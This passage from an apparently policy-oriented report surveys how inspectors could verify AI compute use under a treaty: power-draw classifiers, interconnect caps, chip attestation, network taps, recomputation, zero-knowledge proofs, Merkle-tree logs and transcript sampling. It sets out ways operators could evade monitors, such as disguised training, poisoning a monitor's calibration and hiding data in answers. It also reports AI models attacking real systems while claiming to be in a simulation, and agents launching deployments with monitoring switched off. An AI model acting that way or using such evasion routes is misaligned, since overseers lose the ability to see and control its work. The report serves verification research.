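An inspector can avoid this problem by bringing her own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier using only the current separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because the chip briefly draws less current while it waits for its memory.

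They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. When tested on disguises left out of its training data, a classifier caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of training that changes only a small set of weights, and the classifier caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power raised that rate to at least 98 per cent.

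At a site with 100,000 chips, a meter on the main power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this option using simulated power data. Their method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

Of the eight simulated disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per step were very effective. The best version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still detected 87 per cent of such runs. In a small test with real training, this disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. An operator could also smooth the power draw with batteries, which some sites may install anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have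 to put their meter between the batteries and the chips.

Power is a much poorer guide to how much work the chips are doing. The energy an operation takes depends on the numbers involved and their format, which the operator chooses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes pairs of jobs that used the same total energy on an Nvidia A100, even though one job in each pair contained hidden work, which took up to 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. The research agents used only 7 per cent of the imaginary site's 72 million chip-hours, so a power meter alone might not reveal them.

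Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach that fits well with a system of declarations. He recorded the declared work on one H200 and had the monitor flag anything that looked different, without showing it examples of cheating. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for most of that time and served requests for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate for a busy service is very uncertain.

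This monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any more alarms on declared work. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

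### Customers or research agents?

None of these studies tests whether outside signals can separate inference for customers from inference for research agents. Separating them is likely to be difficult because a company can use the same model for both, in which case the chips perform the same operations. Kimpson's monitor would probably accept research agents as declared work at any site that had declared inference.

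Research agents work for hours at a time, call tools often, reread long notes and don't stop at night. This might not distinguish them from customer use, because companies also sell coding agents that work this way, and a large service has customers in every time zone. Some research also involves bulk inference, such as testing a new model on thousands of questions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that bulk inference can have a regular cycle like training. That cycle might attract an inspector's attention, but it could also come from customers, who buy bulk inference too.

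The amount of traffic leaving the site is another possible clue, since most customers are elsewhere. Suppose the imaginary site declared its 5 million chip-hours of research agents as customer use, bringing declared customer use to 35 million chip-hours. At 500 tokens a second per chip, inspectors would expect 63 trillion tokens to cross the site's boundary in a month, or about 250 terabytes at four bytes a token. If the agents' traffic stayed inside, they would measure about 216 terabytes. The difference is small enough to have an innocent explanation, especially since images take up far more data than text. The company could also make up the difference by sending about 110 megabits a second of meaningless traffic.

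Connections inside the site look more promising. Research agents have to start experiments and change training code, so their commands must reach the computers that do this work. A customer's agent normally has no reason to contact those computers. Inspectors could compare the declared wiring plan with the actual links and watch for traffic between the inference servers and the experiment cluster. However, the commands are short text, so they could be sent indirectly, including through an ordinary customer account.

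Researchers could test how useful these clues are by running the same model on the same chips for chatbot users, for customers' coding agents and for agents doing AI research. The comparison between the two kinds of agent would matter most, because a company hiding its AI research would make it look like a coding service.

Even the distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may look more alike as their designs converge, and notes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

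### Limiting the traffic between chips

Scher and Thiergart favour an interconnect limit, which caps traffic between small groups of chips. The limit is meant to make large training runs about 100 times slower, so inspectors would have less need to recognise them. The equipment only has to measure and restrict the amount of traffic, unlike a network tap that fingerprints its content.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, a 100,000-fold difference. The paper proposed a cap of 1 megabyte a second. Image generation came closest to the cap, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so a real system would have to make an exception for loading without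 creating a loophole.

They also tried a training method in which the servers exchange results only once every 500 steps. It cut the data sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At the proposed cap, sending 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours, compared with nearly four months for 10 terabytes. Each exchange takes longer for larger models, and a single one for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 23 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap withstands basic attempts to get around it, though they acknowledge that the mechanism has major downsides and that their small test was not very realistic.

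Lucid Computing proposes a looser cap of 1 gigabit a second for each group of 72 chips, and would send requests to groups at random so that the groups couldn't easily cooperate on training. It estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than today's would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. The estimate comes from an analysis by Claude, and nobody has yet tested the design. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's largest.

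Research agents could work almost as they do now. Under Lucid Computing's design, an agent's tools would run outside the group of chips and return their results as new requests, as they would for customers' agents. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort together wrote about 13 megabits of text a second, or 1.3 per cent of one group's traffic allowance. Even if they read a hundred times as much as they wrote, their traffic would be about 1.3 times that allowance, and a company would spread the work over many groups.

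The cap wouldn't prevent small experiments either, because a group of chips can train a model without any outside traffic. On Lucid Computing's assumptions, one group could perform 10²² training operations in about ten hours and repeat the original transformer's training in less than three minutes. Lucid Computing would ban such use and inspect the machines, but inspectors would probably also need power sensors to notice it. The cap, which blocks large runs, therefore works well with a classifier used to look for small ones.

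Developers might eventually find training methods that need even less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, discusses related restrictions, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author guesses that finding ways around them would take at least a year "absent rapid AI-driven R&D". That condition matters here because research agents could look for workarounds while the restrictions were in force.

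### When a signal justifies an inspection

A signal can justify a visit even when it is far too weak to support an accusation. Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation and often turns out to have an innocent cause. The operator might have made a mistake in the declaration or had to run something unexpected.

The strongest grounds for an inspection are a training signal at a site the state has declared inference-only. Inspectors can wait to see whether the signal persists, because a large training run lasts for weeks and an extra day of readings removes many false alarms. They could then ask the operator what was running and check the most likely innocent explanations, such as a bulk evaluation. The parties should agree in advance on how long a signal must last and how quickly inspectors may enter. Otherwise, the operator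 could stall by disputing access until the training run is finished.

A single reading from one chip would be a poor reason to send inspectors, because even a low false alarm rate produces frequent false alarms across a large site. The absence of alarms is also weak evidence of compliance, especially if the operator could have influenced what the monitor recorded.

To detect research agents, inspectors would need several clues at once. Suppose inference at a site stays high when customer demand falls, and traffic to the experiment cluster rises during the same hours. A customer's overnight job and an engineer's scheduled tests could still explain this pattern, but inspectors could reasonably ask which accounts sent the requests and who started the experiments.

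## Confirming which model ran and what it computed

Power and traffic readings can suggest that a site is running inference, but they don't identify the model. A verifier could rely on signed reports from the chips about what they are running. Alternatively, equipment on the cables could fingerprint everything that enters and leaves a cluster, and the verifier could later have a random sample of the work recomputed. Recomputation needs far more equipment, but rivals are more likely to accept it because neither has to trust the other's chips.

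### Signed reports from the chips

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about what it is running. The maker gives each chip a secret key at the factory and publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature. When a job starts, the chip computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of its own firmware and of the program it is about to run. That program can add a measurement of the model's weights as it loads them.

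The verifier then sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements. The verifier checks that the number matches, since an earlier report would contain a different one. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved programs and models.

Cloud companies already sell this service to customers who want to keep their data private. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that it is fast but requires trusting the chip's vendor and the design of the chip's protected area. A rival state probably wouldn't accept that, though a bank might.

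Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would rely on keys from an American company, which could have kept copies and used them to sign false reports. American inspectors in China would have less reason to doubt an Nvidia key, but China would control the chip, and its engineers could spend years trying to extract the key. If the chip were made by Huawei, the Americans would also have to worry that the company had kept a copy of the key.

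Examining the chips more closely might not help. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends giving up on a general-purpose processor that both rivals trust.

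### Fingerprinting the traffic

In Cankaya's alternative, taps on the network cables send the verifier only commitments, which are fingerprints of the data. The inspected state keeps the data, which includes customers' conversations and company secrets, and has to produce it if the verifier later asks.

The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter, for example, is little more than two glass fibres fused together, and either side can check one under a microscope. Splitters let the company see every bit that the verifier's tap sends out, so the tap can't secretly pass anything on. Stock exchanges already use similar monitoring equipment at high speed.

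The cost depends on where the taps go. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, while tapping the much faster links between its chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, the external taps would cost under $1 million and the internal taps between $20 million and $150 million.

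Taps in the cheapest position would miss most of what research agents do if their tools and experiments are on site. Cankaya's system design also allows taps around a pod of a few hundred chips. These taps would record an agent's command to start an experiment in another pod.

A company could try to hide messages in permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can choose freely, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a signal. Some of those parts have to be random for security, and whoever picked the random numbers could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

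The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it recomputes an answer, the company can use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips writing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The company could also leak about one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures.

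When Cankaya and colleagues published the gateway design in April 2026, they had simulated it in software but not built it. They also assume that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building. Guards and sensors would have to ensure this, because servers can also send signals by radio or through their power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but could not eliminate them.

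### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose someone with a customer account asks a model to make a piece of chip code run faster. The request enters a pod through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap fingerprints the continuous stream of data in blocks, without separating it into individual requests.

The tap sends the fingerprints out over an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the company a copy. The company compares this copy with fingerprints it computes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides store the fingerprints and their arrival times. The company keeps the original data and writes a manifest listing which fingerprints belong to which requests.

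Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick the fingerprints that cover this request. It sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room at the data centre. The company must supply the matching data, the manifest entry and the settings under which the model ran.

The room holds at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the company's side, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each reassembles the request and checks it against the fingerprints. Running the model again takes powerful AI chips, which nobody fully trusts, so a small, simple computer supervises them. It gives the AI chips the request but not the recorded answer, so a tampered chip can't copy the answer and has to do the computation.

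Each system then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the work broke any rule. The results leave the room only if they match. If the systems find no problem, the verifier learns only that these fingerprints passed.

If the company can't produce data that matches the fingerprints, it fails the check. A recomputed answer that differs from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false claim, a wrong setting or an equipment fault. If the systems produce different results, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate. A deliberate mismatch could still leak one bit of information, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

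### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 record in 1,000 is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in 3,000 random checks is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The total number of records barely affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample.

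| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The formula assumes that the company commits to its records before it can know which ones the verifier will pick, and that a check always exposes a false record. It also assumes that the records are complete, since sampling can't detect work that never crossed a tap.

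Sampling is least likely to catch violations that are small compared with the site's total traffic. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. If an unapproved model had done that work inside such a fleet, and each message counted as one request, about 1 record in 23,000 would have been false. A verifier who checked 3,000 records from those 88 hours would have had a 12 per cent chance of catching a false one. Agents tend to produce long sessions, so the verifier could improve its odds by sampling those more heavily.

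Checking a few thousand records takes little compute. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model with 100 billion active parameters. Counting only the raw arithmetic, three ordinary server processors could recompute them in a day. Imitating an AI chip's exact behaviour in software would take at least ten times as much compute.

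### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is only useful if an honest company's work comes out the same the second time. With AI models it often doesn't, because computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add huge numbers of values in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together. In one test, researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers.

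*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows small differences between the company's output and the verifier's, and measures them. A model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company and the verifier use the same seed, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match exactly. The verifier then measures how far the remaining tokens are from the ones it would have picked. This adds no work for the company, and the verifier can process a finished answer faster than the company generated it.

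In tests, the method needed no more than 300 tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from cheaper versions whose weights had been rounded to four bits. A different model would usually be much easier to spot. The method did worse when the company and the verifier used different chips. With one model, it could then no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers.

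Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed copies of the model's internal calculations, which exposed the four-bit versions within two tokens. But this comparison can't prove that the model wrote the text, because a company could write anything it liked, run the approved model over it and record genuine internal calculations. The token test with a shared seed can show that the model wrote the text.

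Cankaya's *Bit-Exact* paper goes further and removes the differences. Cankaya found that widely used inference software repeats its work exactly if the company records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number to the log at each step.

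The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the company. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how Nvidia's chips round. For one part of a small open model, it reproduced every value computed by four types of Nvidia chip. In a more complicated part, all 71 million values matched. With an exact match, the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences, which the company could use to hide a message. The match also confirms which chips and software the company used.

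The exceptions were some programs that unpack compressed weights. They add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so their results vary from run to run. The affected models included Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A treaty could require companies to avoid such programs, and most modern inference software already does. But Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, so an agreement with China would need the same work for Huawei's.

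### Checking what is in memory

A site could answer every challenge correctly and still use spare capacity for a second, unapproved model. To rule this out, the verifier can fill a machine's memory with random data and then require the machine to return randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the memory holds all that data, it has no room for another model. The company then reloads the approved model.

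The time limit is meant to stop a machine from storing the random data elsewhere. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya thought precise equipment could measure that difference, but knew of no demonstration over a data centre's network. Wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its storage drives would take hours.

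### Proofs that need no sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, then produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular request. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights, and none of its equipment has to handle the company's secrets.

Proving an answer takes much more computation than producing it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. The table compares this system with others that Solberg and Xia et al. discuss.

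| System | What it proves | Time on one AI chip | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Slow |
| Solberg's system | A complete answer from a 32-billion-parameter model, 4,096 tokens in all | 92.5 seconds | Gradually reveals the weights |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | By default, one token that follows 1,024 others, from a 400-billion-parameter model | About 9 seconds | Doesn't check random choices of tokens |
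| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning (light extra training) on a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself | Covers only a small add-on to the weights |

Each of Solberg's proofs leaks a little information about the weights, so a company could issue about 20,000 of them before an outsider could reconstruct a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment to them covers only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit and restricts the proving work to the parts of the model that a request used.

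With random sampling, even the slowest system in the table might be practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were false. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips for the same result.

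These systems also prove the computation of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version and the original had the same most likely next token 86 per cent of the time. A company would therefore have to serve customers the simplified version, or the verifier would have to accept differences that could hide a message. Proving the original with all its rounding is possible in principle but would take even more computation.

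### Why training is harder to recompute

A verifier can recompute a single answer from the weights and a few thousand tokens of text. To repeat one step of a large training run, the verifier needs the weights as they stood at that moment, the update data stored with them and the batch of training examples, which together can come to many terabytes. Evidence from training is also harder to capture, because a run may span a whole cluster and the taps have to surround all of it or sample the very fast links inside.

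Training is also less repeatable. Cankaya left it out of the *Bit-Exact* experiments because the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, often uses programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

The best-known method for checking training is Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used. The verifier reruns the training for some of the intervals, especially those in which the weights changed most. The rerun never matches the saved weights exactly, so the verifier accepts a result that is close enough.

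Critics attacked that tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) explains that a cheat can exploit a loose limit on distance, and that longer intervals make this easier. A developer that never carried out its declared training might record a series of weights in which each set is close enough to pass. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Fang and colleagues as a reason to be careful about what a successful rerun establishes.

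Newer methods try to leave less room for cheating. *OVIG* compares the weight changes from each rerun and bases its tolerance on the differences between honest runs on different chips. *ReplayAudit* has the developer seal a record of every step before the verifier picks some steps at random to check. Both were designed for customers who pay a company to train a model, but a government would put far more effort into cheating than such a company would.

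The strongest reply is to make training exactly repeatable, so that the verifier doesn't have to tolerate small differences that a state could exploit. Cankaya notes that programs with a fixed order of addition exist, and that DeepSeek already prefers them because they make training more stable and faults easier to reproduce. If other developers did the same, the verifier's main problems would be the volume of data and the computing power needed to rerun the training.

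Another approach is to test the trained model without checking the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes about 131 seconds to generate, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. This would help confirm that a declared model is as capable as the company claims, but it wouldn't show how the company trained the model.

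### The pilots

Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The company is also working on memory wiping. Its first test suggested that wiping a full rack would take about 24 hours and could leave more than 100 terabytes of hidden reserve space on the drives unwiped. Keeping drives out of the monitored racks would avoid most of that problem.

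Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team has the job of defeating the monitoring. It controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce more credible evidence than a developer's tests of its own product.

Neither pilot reproduces the conditions of a treaty. A rack is much easier to seal than a building with 100,000 chips, and the owner of a test site wants the monitoring to work. If the checking equipment in Amodo's pilot also uses H200s, DiFR will run under the conditions that suit it best. A test with Chinese chips on one side and American chips on the other would be more informative.

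### A correct answer can still be AI research

Recomputation would work well for checking compliance with a rule about which models may do AI research. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month lag, for example, it could confirm that a company's declared research agents were running on a model old enough to qualify. It would be much less useful for finding research that the company had declared as something else.

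Suppose the imaginary site with 100,000 chips again reports its research agents as customer use. The agents account for 5 million of the 35 million chip-hours in that entry. If the verifier checked 20 sessions, picked at random in proportion to the chip-hours they used, it would have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one research session. But that session would pass, because the data would match its fingerprint, the model would be on the approved list and the recomputed answer would be identical to the original.

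The request to speed up a piece of chip code would pass for the same reasons. A person or a program would have to read the session and trace the code to learn whether it ended up in the company's next training run.

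## Records of internal AI use and inspectors' access to them

To find out whether a faster piece of chip code was used in a training run, an inspector needs the company's records of who wrote the code and where it went. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own use. A rival's inspectors would also need to know that the records were complete and unaltered, and they would need a way to check them without obtaining the company's research.

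### Which records would show automation

Suppose an agent finds a change to the training code that helps a model learn faster. The transcript of its session contains the request, the agent's notes and every command it ran. The code repository holds the change and its author's name. The experiment queue lists the tests, the account that launched them and the chips they used. The compute budget shows which team's allocation the tests used. An approval record shows who accepted the change, and the release notes for the next internal model list it among the improvements.

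An inspector would learn most by comparing these records. The code repository might credit an engineer with code that, according to the transcript, an agent wrote. An engineer who approved 4,000 lines of code 20 seconds after receiving them can't have read them. To see whether people still direct the research, the inspector could look for long series of experiments in which each one starts soon after the previous result, with no human messages in between.

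The internal release notes matter because some models never get a public name. One of the four models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's security tests in 2026 was an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Cankaya proposes that developers give an independent body a commitment to every saved version of a model and get approval before using a model, even inside the company.

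### How to make a log tamper-evident

A company could edit its records before an inspection, so the verifier needs a fingerprint of them taken when they were made. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, usually of 256 bits. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The invented log below has four entries.

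| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | An agent starts a session to speed up training |
| 2 | 09:40 | The agent changes the training code |
| 3 | 10:05 | The agent launches an experiment |
| 4 | 11:30 | An engineer approves the change |

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it. If H(x) is the fingerprint of x and + means joining two pieces of data, the chain is

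c₁ = H(entry 1)

c₂ = H(c₁ + entry 2)

c₃ = H(c₂ + entry 3)

c₄ = H(c₃ + entry 4).

If the company later rewrites entry 2 to attribute the code change to a person, c₂, c₃ and c₄ all change. A verifier who received c₄ at 11:30 would notice the mismatch. But to check entry 2 against c₄, she has to recompute every later link, which is impractical if the log grows by millions of entries a day.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining the fingerprints in pairs:

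h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2), h₃ = H(entry 3), h₄ = H(entry 4)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ + h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ + h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ + h₃₄).

The company signs the root, the time and the number of entries, and sends them to the verifier, perhaps every hour. The signature stops the company from later denying that it sent that root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 2, the company gives the verifier the entry along with h₁ and h₃₄. The verifier computes h₂ from the entry, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, and combines that with h₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, entry 2 was in the log when the company signed the root. The verifier sees only fingerprints of the other three entries. In a log of 100 million entries, the proof needs 27 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte.

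A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the company sent a signed root, H(h₁₂ + h₃), after entry 3. After entry 4, the company provides h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. The verifier recomputes the old root from the first two, then the new root as H(h₁₂ + H(h₃ + h₄)). If both match the signed versions, the company has only added to the end of the log. It can't insert the engineer's approval before the experiment, because the old root would no longer match.

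A verifier could guess a short entry such as "approved" and test the guess against the fingerprint, so the company should add a random number to each entry. The company can rewrite any entry made since it last sent a root, which is a reason to send roots often.

Certificate Transparency, a public system for web security, has used Merkle trees in this way since 2013. Browsers trust a website if it has a certificate from one of many approved issuers. In 2011 a hacker broke into a Dutch issuer, DigiNotar, and created false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing logs of certificates that anyone can search. In 2015 Google found in one of these logs that an issuer owned by the security company Symantec had created a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

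A Certificate Transparency log operator could also show different versions of its log to different people. Each version would pass its own checks, so those people have to compare the signed roots they received. Under a treaty, the verifier could compare roots with the company's own government and a third country.

### An intact log can still be incomplete

All these proofs can show that nobody has altered the entries (integrity), but not that the company recorded everything it should have (completeness). If an agent's session never enters the log, the Merkle tree is still valid.

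Companies lose records this way by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting intended for internal use disabled both the software that blocks dangerous biological content and the logging of chats that the software flagged. A Merkle tree built on that log would have passed every check even though the log lacked the entries that mattered. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later ran a model over them, which flagged 1,197 as high risk.

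Anthropic also had trouble finding all the relevant transcripts after its models broke into outside systems. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident.

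AI agents can also cause gaps in the records. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a company cheated, and a company that did cheat can blame a wrong setting or a misbehaving agent.

The verifier can partly check the log by comparing it with evidence that the company doesn't control. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) explains that the IAEA works this way, comparing what a state reports with what its inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. A nuclear site lists all its material by type, quantity and location, and the IAEA checks whether the amounts add up from one report to the next.

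For AI research, the verifier could start by comparing the transcripts with the declared chip-hours. The imaginary site with 100,000 chips declared 5 million chip-hours for research agents in a month, so its transcripts should contain roughly as many tokens as those chips could have processed in that time. Because the match would never be exact, the parties would have to accept some difference. If they accepted 5 per cent, the company could leave out the transcripts from 250,000 chip-hours of work, enough to keep about 350 chips busy all month. On the earlier assumptions, those chips could support anywhere from 170 to 17,500 agents, depending on how much the agents read.

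A better test is for the verifier to pick a few random seconds of traffic recorded by a network tap and ask for the session it belongs to. If the company can't produce one, a record is missing. The verifier could also choose one of the finished model's improvements and ask for the sessions, experiments and approvals behind it. The company would need to explain any method in the training code that has no recorded history.

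Certificate Transparency logs are closer to complete because an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack signed receipts from public logs. A treaty could similarly require a receipt for every job that runs on a company's chips and every change to its training code. The company controls the software that would enforce this rule, so inspectors would have to pick running jobs at random and ask for their receipts. Even then, an engineer could retype an AI agent's idea under her own name, and the company could ignore the rule at an undeclared site.

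### How much inspectors could read

Pistillo and colleagues infer from the number of transcripts flagged by monitoring software that agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI's published figures imply that its software passes 10 to 100 of every million coding sessions to people.

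Reading 100 million transcripts a week would take about two million people working full-time, if each transcript took 45 minutes. Reading only the flagged ones is a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it wouldn't help a treaty inspector much, because there is no reason for ordinary AI research to be flagged.

A team of 30 inspectors, each reading ten transcripts a day, could read 1,500 in a five-day week. The table shows one way to divide them into samples. The last column shows how common a problem must be for each sample to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once, assuming the inspector recognises it.

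| How inspectors choose the transcripts | Number per week | Smallest problem they would probably catch |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole log | 600 | Forbidden research in 1 of 200 transcripts |
| At random from sessions that touched training code, experiments or monitoring software | 500 | A missing approval in 1 of 170 such sessions |
| By tracing random code changes in the newest internal model | 200 | A false author for 1 of 67 changes |
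| By matching random moments in the network-tap records | 100 | A missing transcript for 1 of 33 moments |
| At random from the company's own flags | 100 | A mishandled flag in 1 of 33 cases |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, since 1 in 200 could mean 500,000 transcripts a week. An effort like OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem might add only 10,000, one for each agent, and the 600 random picks would have about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them.

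Sampling long sessions more heavily would help, as it does with recomputation. But those agents wrote about 13 million tokens each, and a person reading full-time would need roughly four months to read one such transcript. Inspectors would have to read excerpts, and a company could hide the revealing part in the middle of the transcript.

The sample would also miss research the company had split into many short sessions that each looked like routine maintenance. For work with two purposes, such as writing faster chip code, tracing changes back from the newest model would help most, because it starts with code the company actually used for training.

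Inspectors should also give more weight to what an agent did than to its explanation. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic at first took these statements as a sign that the model believed this. After more analysis, including reruns with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the model's own account.

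Records are also of no use until someone reviews them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for admitting foreign inspectors to a site with legitimate secrets. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state may negotiate how much the inspectors see, which is known as managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or admit only one inspector to a particular room.

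A state that withholds access has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. For example, if it won't let them into a workshop, it might show them delivery records or let them take samples outside.

Some of these rules would suit AI research well. A company could redact the details of a training method while showing inspectors who had proposed and approved it. Inspectors could be limited to asking whether an agent carried out an activity on an agreed list, much as chemical inspectors can be limited to testing for listed chemicals. But letting the company log off its computers would defeat the purpose of the visit, because the evidence is on them.

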